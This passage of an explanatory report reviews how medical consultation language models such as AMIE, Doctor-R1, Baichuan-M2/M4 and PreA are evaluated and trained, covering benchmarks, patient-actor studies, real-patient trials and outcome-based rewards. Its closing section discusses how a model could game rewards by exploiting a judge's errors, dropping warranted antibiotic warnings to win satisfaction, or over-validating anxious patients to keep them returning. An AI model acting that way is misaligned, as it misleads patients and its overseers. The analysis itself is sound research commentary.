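so nine criteria earn nothing, ten earn about 5 points and all 30 earn 100. GPT-5.2 came first with 32.9, followed by M3 with 27.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 26.9. Medical training thus seems to have put M3 ahead of nine general models, including Alibaba's own, and behind one. Newer general models have since replaced most of those in the comparison.

The team set the minimum at ten because doctors met roughly that many criteria. Hospital doctors wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other doctors found that these answers met an average of 10.2 criteria out of 30, or 34%. The 11 models met between 40% and 52%, even though GPT-5.1 graded them more strictly than doctors would have. These scores don't show that all 11 models give better advice than a doctor, because rubrics favour thoroughness and doctors tend to write short answers. A correct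 answer in three sentences can't mention 30 things. M2's reward also uses rubric scores, so it favours thoroughness too.

OpenAI's newer benchmark, HealthBench Professional, is meant to correct for this by adjusting scores for the length of the reply. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses this adjustment in its own tests. The 525 cases come from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a model, so they are more realistic than HealthBench's mostly synthetic ones. But because the person asking is a clinician, the benchmark provides little evidence of how a model treats patients. The model again writes only the next reply.

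*MDIA* (2026) also found a fault in the standard test code. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user sends a second message that refines the question, but the code gives the model only the last message. The model is then graded as if it had seen the earlier context. The same paper warns of a conflict of interest when the company that publishes a benchmark also sells models. This applies equally to OpenAI's benchmarks and Baichuan's ScanBench, and to a lesser degree to MAQuE, whose team overlaps with Doctor-R1's.

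The ClinConsensus results also show where the models are weakest. They met general criteria, such as those on communication and disclaimers, 60% of the time, but criteria specific to the case only 39% of the time. On drug interactions and contraindications, the average score was 17.8. GPT-5.2, the best model in the test, scored 26.0 there, compared with 45.2 on health education. It was much better at explaining a condition than at noticing that a patient shouldn't take a particular drug, and failing to notice that would harm the woman with the ulcer.

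## How people rate and use these systems in controlled studies

Doctor-R1's high empathy scores come from an automatic judge, so Lai and colleagues also asked people. Five paid raters without medical training read pairs of anonymised consultations about the same case, by Doctor-R1 and four other models. They chose the better one on four criteria:

- **Coherence:** the model gets to the main information with a few connected questions and doesn't repeat itself.
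- **Adherence:** it keeps to the role of a doctor and avoids mechanical, AI-like language.
- **Clarity:** its questions are concise and easy for a patient to understand.
- **Empathy:** its tone conveys care, respect and support.

Doctor-R1 came first on all four. The ranking uses win rates, which leave out ties:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{\text{wins}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses}}$$

A win rate that excludes ties can mislead when quoted by itself. If raters preferred one model in 30 of 100 comparisons, preferred its rival in 10 and saw no difference in 60, the model's win rate would be 75%, although the raters mostly had no preference. Lai and colleagues' chart shows the ties separately.

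These results match the MAQuE scores for empathy but not for clarity, on which MAQuE's automatic judge ranked Doctor-R1 seventh of eleven models. Lai and colleagues nonetheless consider the results consistent with the MAQuE scores. The smaller comparison may have included weaker models, or raters who liked Doctor-R1's tone may also have favoured it on the other criteria.

Readers of a transcript can compare two versions of the same consultation, which no patient can do. They can also test whether the wording is clear, because if they don't know what "angina" means, the woman with the burning chest may not know either. But they can't tell whether she would have felt hurried, kept quiet about an embarrassing symptom or wanted to ask something else. The patient in these conversations was presumably a language model, so nobody had the experience that the raters were judging.

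The four criteria also cover little of the end of a consultation. Clarity is rated for the model's questions but not for its explanation of the diagnosis, and no criterion measures whether the advice was right.

### Actors who talked to AMIE

Actors who play patients can report more than people who only read the conversation, because they take part in it. Google used actors to test AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a language-model system for diagnostic conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, which was modelled on a standard exam in which actors play patients and examiners mark medical trainees.

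Twenty actors, half in Canada and half in India, acted out 159 cases. They did each case twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order. Each chat lasted at most 20 minutes, and the actors didn't know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about the conversation. Three specialists from a pool of 33 then rated each consultation and the resulting diagnoses and plans.

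The actors rated AMIE significantly higher than they rated the doctors on 25 of 26 criteria. The exception was acknowledging mistakes, which applied in only 46 cases. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria. Its diagnoses were also more accurate than the doctors', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis on the list or the first ten.

Specialists rated AMIE better than the doctors on 30 of 32 measures, but the two exceptions are important for unsupported advice. AMIE was not significantly better at judging when a patient needed escalation, for example to an in-person visit, or at avoiding invented information. The total is therefore a poor guide to the failures most likely to hurt someone.

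AMIE also didn't seem to ask better questions than the doctors. When Tu and colleagues had it diagnose patients from the doctors' conversations, it was about as accurate as with its own, so its advantage came from interpreting the answers. Baichuan's M3 did beat doctors at questioning on ScanBench, but that test counts facts on a checklist, while Tu and colleagues measured how useful the answers were for the diagnosis.

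Actors playing patients can report whether the doctor dealt with worries they raised and gave them a chance to ask questions. An actor playing the woman with the burning chest would also know about her ulcer and could notice that nobody had asked about it. However, the actors in this study were medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, so a word like "angina" would not have confused them, and they weren't in pain or afraid. Doctor-R1's five lay readers are probably a better test of whether the language is plain.

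### Whether text chat held the doctors back

A more basic problem with the comparison is that doctors rarely take a history by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. They also couldn't use their voice or facial expression to show concern. AMIE's replies were significantly longer and more structured, and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made them look as if they had taken more time to write. Patients are generally more satisfied when a doctor spends longer with them.

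A later pilot with patient actors gives some idea of how much the medium matters. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) compared a newer AMIE with doctors by text, by audio and by video with sound. The scores, in percent, come from automatic grading against a rubric for each case:

| Measure | Medium | AMIE | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taking a history | Text | 78.3 | 57.5 |
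| Taking a history | Audio | 78.3 | 77.5 |
| Taking a history | Video | 81.7 | 72.5 |
| Communication and education | Text | 95.0 | 72.5 |
| Communication and education | Audio | 95.0 | 70.0 |
| Communication and education | Video | 90.0 | 72.5 |

The doctors took much better histories by audio than by text chat, nearly matching AMIE, but their communication scores hardly changed. If these scores are right, text chat explains much of AMIE's lead in history-taking but not its lead in communication. The pilot was small, and many of the scores had confidence intervals of roughly ten points either way. An automatic grader may also undervalue a doctor's reassuring voice.

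Google has used the same kind of study for other tasks. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors played patients in 105 cases with 19 doctors and a version of AMIE that can also interpret images. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with 21 doctors on 100 cases that lasted several visits. Google has since tested AMIE with real patients (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, 2026).

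### How AMIE learned its manner

The AMIE in the 159-case study didn't have a reward like Doctor-R1's. Google built it on PaLM 2, an older general model, and fine-tuned it on real and simulated conversations, along with medical questions and notes. Each round of simulated training went as follows:

1. AMIE played both the doctor and the patient, using case descriptions that it had written from web searches. It also played a moderator, who decided when the conversation was over.
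2. Another copy of AMIE, the critic, knew the diagnosis and commented on the doctor's replies.
3. The doctor started the consultation again with these comments. This happened twice.
4. The team removed conversations that had failed to reach an accurate diagnosis and fine-tuned the next version of AMIE on the others.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions.

The first version of *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) lists the critic's criteria. The doctor had to show empathy and professionalism, ask no more than one or two questions at a time, and avoid repeating questions. It also had to gather enough information to identify at least two likely diagnoses, and give accurate replies without revealing that it was an AI.

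Communication affected AMIE's training through written advice, not a score. Tu and colleagues call the correct diagnosis a "proxy reward signal" and used it only to decide which conversations to keep. A kind consultation with the wrong diagnosis was supposed to be discarded, whereas its turns could still earn points under Doctor-R1's reward.

AMIE's manner in the study also came partly from instructions to revise each reply before sending it, using a list of requirements that included showing empathy. The actors' ratings are good evidence that a language model can seem kinder than doctors in text chat, but they don't show whether training or instructions made the difference. They also don't show how patients would respond to the same replies if they knew a machine had written them, because both AMIE and the doctors had instructions to keep their identity secret.

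### Members of the public with a language model

In the AMIE study, specialists judged the diagnoses that the system submitted, but did not check what the actors would have concluded. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what users conclude, with 1,298 adults in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each case. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

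Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three general language models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses. The team also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows the percentage of correct responses:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
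| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Participant names one at the end | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2 | under 44.2 | under 44.2 |

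The control group chose a course of action about as well as the people who used a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was.

In the first three rows, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often, on average, when they had to talk to a participant. The participants then named one in their final answers at least 34 points less often than the models had in those conversations. So more information was lost after the model had mentioned a relevant condition than before.

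Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. Consultation models are meant to solve this problem. If the woman with the burning chest asks only which antacid to buy, a model trained to ask about exertion may still get her to mention the stairs.

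The larger loss came afterwards, and better questions may do little to reduce it. The woman could hear that her symptoms might mean angina and still decide that she has reflux, and Doctor-R1's final reward doesn't depend on what she concludes.

The study has limits as a guide to consultation models. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models had special training in questioning patients. Newer models could do much better. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients might read the advice more carefully, or be too frightened to take it in. They would also have to describe what they felt in their own words, while the participants had a written description.

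### Simulated users did better than real ones

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models in place of the participants. Each simulated user read a scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. Over 300 conversations, the simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for people.

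The simulated users also varied much less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

Simulations that overestimate performance could still be useful if they showed which cases people find hard. To test this, the team fitted a line that predicted the human score for each scenario from the simulated score. A slope of 1 would mean that scenarios 10 points apart in simulation were also 10 points apart among people. The slopes were only 0.20 to 0.33 for the course of action. They were −0.17 to −0.01 for naming a condition, so the simulated scores there did not show which scenarios people found harder.

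Each model had only ten scenarios, so these slopes are imprecise. The simulated users were also simpler than the patients in MAQuE or in M2's training. More elaborate patients may be more realistic, but developers would have to compare them with real people to find out. This uncertainty is a serious concern for M2 and Doctor-R1, which both trained on simulated patients.

### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

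A patient who gets several suggestions from a model, all likely to be well written, has to decide which to believe. Bean and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how well people do this. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the lists.

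Choosing at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so the participants' own judgement added less than five percentage points. Some may have relied on what they already knew instead of the suggestions, so this figure only approximates their skill.

One reason may be that people treat the model like a person. In the transcripts, two participants seemed to do this when they explained their choices, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant apparently withheld a detail and later used it to check the model's suggestions. This is a better strategy because it tests whether the suggestions fit the case, not how confident the model sounds.

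Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even a careful reader who saw only the second reply would have had little reason to doubt it, since resting in the dark is ordinary advice for a headache.

Bean and colleagues didn't control how the models phrased their suggestions, so their experiment can't separate the effects of good writing and limited medical knowledge. To test this directly, researchers would present sound and unsound advice in the same style, then rewrite both more plainly or more coldly and check whether readers' choices changed. Until that is done, it's safest to treat lay readers' preferences as evidence about tone and wording only.

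### What health services ask patients

Health services have measured patient experience for decades by asking patients. Researchers developed one widely used questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure, for general practitioners in the UK, partly by interviewing patients in richer and poorer areas. It has ten items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), for a total of 10 to 50.

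Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, tested the questionnaire with 774 patients of 17 nurses in Scotland. The patients filled it in straight after their appointment and put it in a sealed box.

The next table compares the ten items with the closest parts of Doctor-R1's reward for each turn:

| CARE item | Closest part of Doctor-R1's reward |
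| --- | --- |
| Making you feel at ease | Empathy and clarity |
| Letting you tell your story | None |
| Really listening | Information gathering, if not listening leads to a wasted question |
| Being interested in you as a whole person | None |
| Fully understanding your concerns | Completeness, which includes addressing concerns |
| Showing care and compassion | Empathy and clarity |
| Being positive | Empathy and clarity, through reassuring language |
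| Explaining things clearly | Empathy and clarity, through simple language |
| Helping you to take control | Completeness, through useful next steps |
| Making a plan of action with you | Completeness, but only for the plan itself |

The rewards largely leave out listening. Repeating a question the patient has already answered should score badly for information gathering, but no score rewards the model for picking up something the patient mentioned in passing. An open prompt such as "Tell me more about that" helps patients tell their story, but it may lower the reward because Doctor-R1's judge gives credit for asking the question most needed to assess urgency.

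Doctor-R1's reward also leaves out shared decisions. The last CARE item is about making a plan *with* the patient, which *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* describes as involving patients in decisions about their treatment. The reward covers only clear and useful next steps, which a model can provide without asking what the patient wants. In the published case of the woman who refused imaging, the model ignored her request for an alternative and still scored 0.72.

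Baichuan-M2's generated rubrics could include a criterion for any of the ten items, but they don't have to. If a simulated patient is short of money, for example, a rubric could reward the model for offering a cheaper treatment. The judge doesn't see the patient's reaction, so M2 can earn points for words that suggest listening, but not for making the patient feel heard.

Researchers who study doctors measure the patient's and the observer's perspectives separately. In *Training residents in patient-centred communication and empathy*, patients filled in the CARE measure and a trained observer rated videos of the consultations. Doctor-R1's lay readers and all the automatic judges are observers. Actors who play patients come closer to the patient's perspective, and *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* adapted the CARE measure for actors who assess medical students. Researchers could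 use the same questionnaire to compare consultation models.

### What a high score from patients means

Patients hardly distinguish between the ten items. In Bikker and colleagues' analysis, all ten depended strongly on one underlying factor, so patients who found a nurse compassionate usually also thought she explained things clearly. This partly supports Doctor-R1's single score for empathy and clarity. But the two ratings may go together because kind nurses usually explain things well too. A model can learn one without the other during training, and Doctor-R1's MAQuE scores suggest that it did.

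Reliable comparisons also need a lot of patients, because people differ in how generously they rate. Bikker and colleagues calculated how far average scores reflected real differences between nurses. Their results closely fit

$$G \approx \frac{n}{n + 40},$$

where $n$ is the number of patients who rate each nurse and $G$ would be 1 for a perfectly reliable comparison. Sixty patients give 0.6. Reaching 0.8, the usual standard for high-stakes decisions, would take about 160. Models may differ from one another more than these nurses did, in which case fewer patients would be enough. Nearly half the patients gave the maximum score of 50, which left little room to tell good nurses from excellent ones.

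The CARE questionnaire asks whether the nurse explained things clearly but not whether the patient understood. Bikker and colleagues also gave patients a questionnaire on enablement, which covers whether they feel more able to understand their illness, cope with it and help themselves. CARE scores correlated at 0.54 with overall satisfaction but only 0.19 with enablement. The many perfect scores probably weakened both correlations, and most appointments were routine checks for long-term conditions, where there may have been little new to understand.

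Even so, a patient can rate a consultation as excellent without being much better able to deal with the illness. The CARE measure also doesn't cover whether the advice was correct, which most patients couldn't judge. The woman with angina might give 50 out of 50 to a doctor who listened carefully and agreed a plan with her but mistakenly sent her home with an antacid.

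## What is known from use with real patients

There appears to be no published trial of HuatuoGPT-o1, Baichuan-M2 or Doctor-R1 with real patients, and HuatuoGPT-o1's developers rule out clinical use. Such evidence is scarce for medical chatbots in general. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* reports that systematic reviews consistently identify the lack of assessment after release as a critical gap.

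The closest evidence comes from trials of other systems. Developers used prompts to shape the two best-studied ones, PreA and AMIE, and didn't add a reward for good consultations, so these trials can't show whether M2's checklists or Doctor-R1's eight scores help patients. They do show how real patients respond to a chatbot and how hard it is to measure harm.

### Baichuan-M4 in Chinese hospitals

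Baichuan showed two hospital projects based on M4 at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. One is an oncology system built with China's National Cancer Center and the Cancer Hospital of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences. The other is an "AI paediatrician" built with the National Center for Children's Health and Beijing Children's Hospital. According to 第一财经's *百川智能WAIC首次展现M4专科能力* (2026), both had begun validation in real clinical settings. The announcement gives no results or patient numbers and doesn't mention who supervises the systems.

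In November, M4 was added to Shandong's provincial medical AI platform. 钛媒体's *百川M4接入山东省级医疗AI平台完成私有化部署* (2026) reports that the platform launched on 5 September and that M4 runs on the National Supercomputing Center's computers in Jinan. Planned uses include supporting diagnosis and treatment, checking medical records and managing chronic disease. Much of this is work for hospital staff, so M4's presence on the platform doesn't mean that it is used to question patients.

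The Shandong announcement included no outcomes and did not describe any arrangements for supervision. NetEase (2026) mentions that M4 came first on a benchmark for tracing medical evidence, but the Jinan centre, which now hosts the model, helped develop that benchmark. The M4 team wants a licensed clinician to review the model's advice on medicines.

Baichuan has published one patient's story, which 杨 relayed. A man with foot pain late at night answered ten rounds of questions, including which toe hurt, whether he had been drinking and whether his uric acid had ever been high. M4 gave gout as the suspected diagnosis, referred him to a rheumatology department and summarised his answers on a card for the doctor, who confirmed the diagnosis after more questions and tests. This is a single case that the company chose for a launch announcement, which would be unlikely to include a misdiagnosis.

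### PreA before a specialist's appointment

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of PreA at two hospitals in western China. PreA, which runs on GPT-4o mini, takes a history on the patient's phone, suggests one to three diagnoses and some tests, and writes a report for the specialist. The researchers refined PreA's instructions with patients, carers, nurses and doctors, and then with simulated patients who had trouble understanding medical information.

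The team randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to see the specialist without it. The analysis covers 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The table compares patients who used PreA alone with those who didn't use it. Results were almost the same with help from staff as with PreA alone.

| Measure | Without PreA | PreA alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of the doctor's consultation, minutes | 4.41 | 3.14 |
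| Ease of communication, rated by patients (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients (1 to 5) | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Satisfaction, rated by patients (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Value of the report for care, rated by doctors (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |

Doctors spent about 11 seconds longer reading PreA's reports than the ordinary ones, but still saved a little over a minute per patient overall. Patients spent three and a half minutes with PreA first, so the whole process took them longer.

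The patients knew whether they had used PreA, which could have influenced their ratings. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, also points out that the ordinary report contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any structured report would look valuable by comparison. The ratings in the table are about the visit to the doctor, so they don't show whether patients found PreA itself kind or clear.

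The trial didn't measure diagnostic accuracy against an independent reference. Tao and colleagues compared a sample of PreA's reports with the doctors' notes and found that the diagnoses agreed in 66.7% of cases. Outright disagreement was rare, and in most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare. But the doctors had seen PreA's report before making their own diagnosis, so they may have agreed partly because of it. To check for this, the team trained a classifier to tell notes written with PreA from notes written without it, which did little better than chance. That is somewhat reassuring, but the test wouldn't detect occasional cases in which a doctor repeated PreA's mistake.

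The trial also did not measure harm. Basu notes that it did not track adverse events or repeat visits. If the woman with the burning chest had used PreA and left after three minutes with an antacid, the trial would have recorded a short consultation and possibly a satisfied patient, but not any harm that followed.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* describes how Google's AMIE talked to 100 patients of a primary care clinic in Boston from April to November 2025. Patient actors had earlier rated AMIE above doctors in text chat. Up to five days before a booked urgent care visit, AMIE took each patient's history by text and presented possible diagnoses. The patient's doctor received the transcript and a summary. This version of AMIE used Google's general Gemini 2.5 models with no medical fine-tuning.

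Unlike the PreA trial, the AMIE study assessed experience, accuracy and safety together. But it had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients did better or worse because of AMIE.

A doctor watched each conversation over a video call and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the chat caused marked distress, the advice was potentially harmful, or the patient asked to stop. No doctor had to stop a conversation, but supervisors stepped in with remarks three times. One remark ruled out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's error of treating a past operation as upcoming.

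A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare harm. If one in 1,000 led to serious harm, a study of this size would still have about a 90% chance of including none. The study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The clinic's staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised angina in the woman with the burning chest and sent her to hospital in time.

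To measure accuracy, three doctors read each patient's records eight weeks after the visit and agreed on a final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointment, AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases. The right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and its first seven in 90%. Real cases measure accuracy better than simulated ones because nobody has written the answer in advance. But no test had confirmed the diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases, and the patients' doctors could read AMIE's suggestions before making their own diagnoses. Independent evaluators rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

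Most patients rated the conversation favourably, and in interviews many called AMIE empathetic and easy to understand. But they gave lower ratings than the actors in earlier studies, and lower ratings than doctors who read the transcripts on all four qualities that both patients and doctors judged, including empathy. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private medical information of their own to protect, which may be why trust had not looked like a problem before. The patients' scores may be a little too high, because they filled in the questionnaire after a doctor had discussed the conversation with them.

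### Two newer experiments

Patients' and clinicians' views also differed in a larger study. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment. They randomly assigned users of the Google Health app to this chatbot or to a control version of the same model with minimal instructions. They analyzed 866 conversations by 802 adults.

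| Share of positive ratings | Control | Preparation chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient was satisfied | 62.0% | 74.0% |
| Clinicians found the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinicians found it fitted the patient's health context | 90.4% | 98.9% |

Only the instructions differed, so good instructions alone can improve both kinds of rating. Patients' and clinicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated, but Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation stronger than 0.30, so a weaker one remains possible. Patients answered the survey after only 460 of the conversations, and those who disliked the chatbot may have skipped it. The clinicians judged whether the text was safe but did not follow patients to see whether anyone came to harm. The study didn't test diagnostic accuracy.

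The largest experiment found that a chatbot can change treatment and leave patients less satisfied. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered patients of a large Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments. The month-long experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time.

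The doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. Among patients with access, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had tests rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users was probably much larger. The team estimates that using it lowered the share who received a prescription by 27 points and raised the share who had tests by 16 points.

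Chen, Li and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to its developers' fear of being sued, since a harmful drug is a bigger legal risk than an unnecessary test. But it is also ordinary good practice to warn patients about medicines before a doctor has examined the patient, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. In either case, a preference that the developer built into the model affected what patients were prescribed.

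Patients with access to this chatbot reported lower satisfaction, less smooth communication and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although some of these estimates are imprecise. With PreA, satisfaction had risen. One likely reason for the difference is that PreA gave the doctor a useful report, while this chatbot gave the patient advice that the doctor might contradict. Return visits to the same hospital within two weeks fell by 1.2 points, a marginally significant change. This was the closest the experiment came to measuring diagnostic accuracy or harm.

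*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial at 16 clinics in Kenya that compared consultations with and without a language model. The model supported the clinician and didn't talk to the patient. *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, a registered trial of a patient-facing system in specialist clinics, began in December 2025 and is still listed as ongoing.

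### Health questions to general chatbots

Far more people ask general chatbots about their health than have taken part in any trial. Chen, Li and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT each week. 第一财经's *每天2000多万人在豆包上“看病”，大厂们的医疗Chatbots靠什么赢？* (2026) gives the same figure as a count of queries, not people, and reports that OpenAI has since raised it to 300 million. Tan and colleagues cite polling which suggests that one in four US adults uses AI for health advice, and that about six in ten of them do so to prepare for a medical appointment.

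Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Baichuan, says the general chatbot Doubao handles more than 20 million health consultations a day in China. Doubao is a competitor's product, so this is not a first-hand count. Chinese hospitals had 4.26 billion visits in 2023, or nearly 12 million a day, but a chatbot question involves much less than a hospital visit. Many of these questions probably used to go to search engines. Zhang Chao, the founder of the medical AI company Zuoshou Doctor, told 第一财经 that 100 to 200 million people a day once searched Baidu for health information.

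Doctors give mixed accounts of patients who arrive with a chatbot's diagnosis. Ten doctors from the Boston study said AMIE's patients arrived with a coherent story, while patients who had looked up their symptoms with other online tools tended to bring conflicting fragments of information that didn't fit their case. These doctors had seen the most AMIE patients in one clinic, and their impressions come from a handful of cases. The doctors surveyed in *Directional AI Advice* found patients who had used the chatbot easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms, but less willing to follow advice.

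### What happens after the conversation as a reward

The rewards of M2, Doctor-R1 and M3 depend on a simulated conversation and, at most, a reference diagnosis. Data from real use could show what happened to the patient afterwards. For example, a model might tell the woman with the burning chest that she has reflux, and three weeks later a hospital might treat her for a heart attack. If the developer could link the conversation to her hospital record, training could penalise the model's reply even if she had liked it and an automatic judge had scored it highly.

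Each possible source of such a reward has its own weakness:

| Information | What it could add | How it could mislead training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis some weeks later | Catches confident mistakes | Patients who never see a doctor drop out, and the doctor may have adopted the model's suggestion |
| Return visits | Catches advice that didn't work | A model could score well by discouraging people from coming back |
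| Complaints | Catches rudeness and ignored requests | Patients can't complain about mistakes they don't notice |
| Satisfaction | Shows whether patients felt heard | Agreeing with the patient may score better than correcting her |
| Continued use | Shows whether the model stays useful in a long illness | Patients who recover leave, while worried ones return |

Return visits fell in the Chinese hospital. The patients may have been healthier, or they may have gone elsewhere or asked the chatbot again. A model rewarded for fewer return visits would receive the same reward in all three cases.

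Rewarding a model for patient satisfaction is even riskier. In the same experiment, patients received fewer antibiotics and were less satisfied. If the chatbot had been rewarded for their satisfaction, training could have taught it to stop warning about antibiotics, whether or not the warnings were right. The lack of correlation in Tan and colleagues' study also suggests that a model trained on patients' ratings might not improve by clinicians' standards.

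Rewarding continued use could harm anxious people most. A patient who gets vague reassurance every evening may keep returning for weeks, when learning that their cough will pass would have given them no reason to come back. The doctors who supervised AMIE named over-validating health anxiety as a possible risk, although nobody had trained AMIE to keep patients talking.

Training on real outcomes is also technically difficult, because GRPO compares several replies to the same message, while a real patient receives only one reply and has only one outcome. Developers could train a second model to predict outcomes and use its predictions as the reward, but the policy could then exploit that model's errors, as it can with any automatic judge. The outcome data would also arrive slowly; the Boston team waited eight weeks for each final diagnosis.

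Recordings of real consultations are not a substitute for data on how those consultations turned out. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of PreA on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics and tested it on 300 simulated patients. Experts' scores for its diagnoses fell from 4.67 to 2.47 out of 5. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases where one was needed, and it picked up the doctors' unfriendly tone. The model learned to imitate hurried doctors from recordings that did not indicate which consultations had gone well.

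One developer, Zuoshou Doctor, says it is training a model on what happens to patients over time. Zhang told 第一财经 that when his grandfather, who was almost 100, had appendicitis, medical chatbots said that operating and not operating were both possible. Zhang wanted to know what would probably happen after each choice. His company is therefore training a model to predict a patient's next state from the treatment, and plans a chatbot that follows patients after they leave hospital. He reports that this approach did somewhat better than ordinary next-token training in small experiments on individual tasks, but he gives no figures. As he describes it, the model is trained to predict outcomes, and they are not used to reward how it talks to patients, though a good predictor could later provide such a reward.

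Raw records are not enough to build such a model. Surgeons often avoid operating on the frailest patients, so the records can make surgery look safer than it would be for a man of almost 100. Zhang says the necessary steps include correcting for such effects and reconstructing each patient's timeline, and that the hardest part is getting hospitals to share data continuously.

According to 杨, Baichuan's M4 keeps track of test results and reactions to medicines across visits to inform the next conversation. Baichuan has not said that it uses patients' outcomes to reward the model.

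Collecting outcomes also depends on patients' trust. Zhang remarks that an insurer would pay to learn that a customer has just been diagnosed with early cancer, if the rules let a company share this. Patients who suspect their information will be used this way may withhold facts that a model needs to answer safely.
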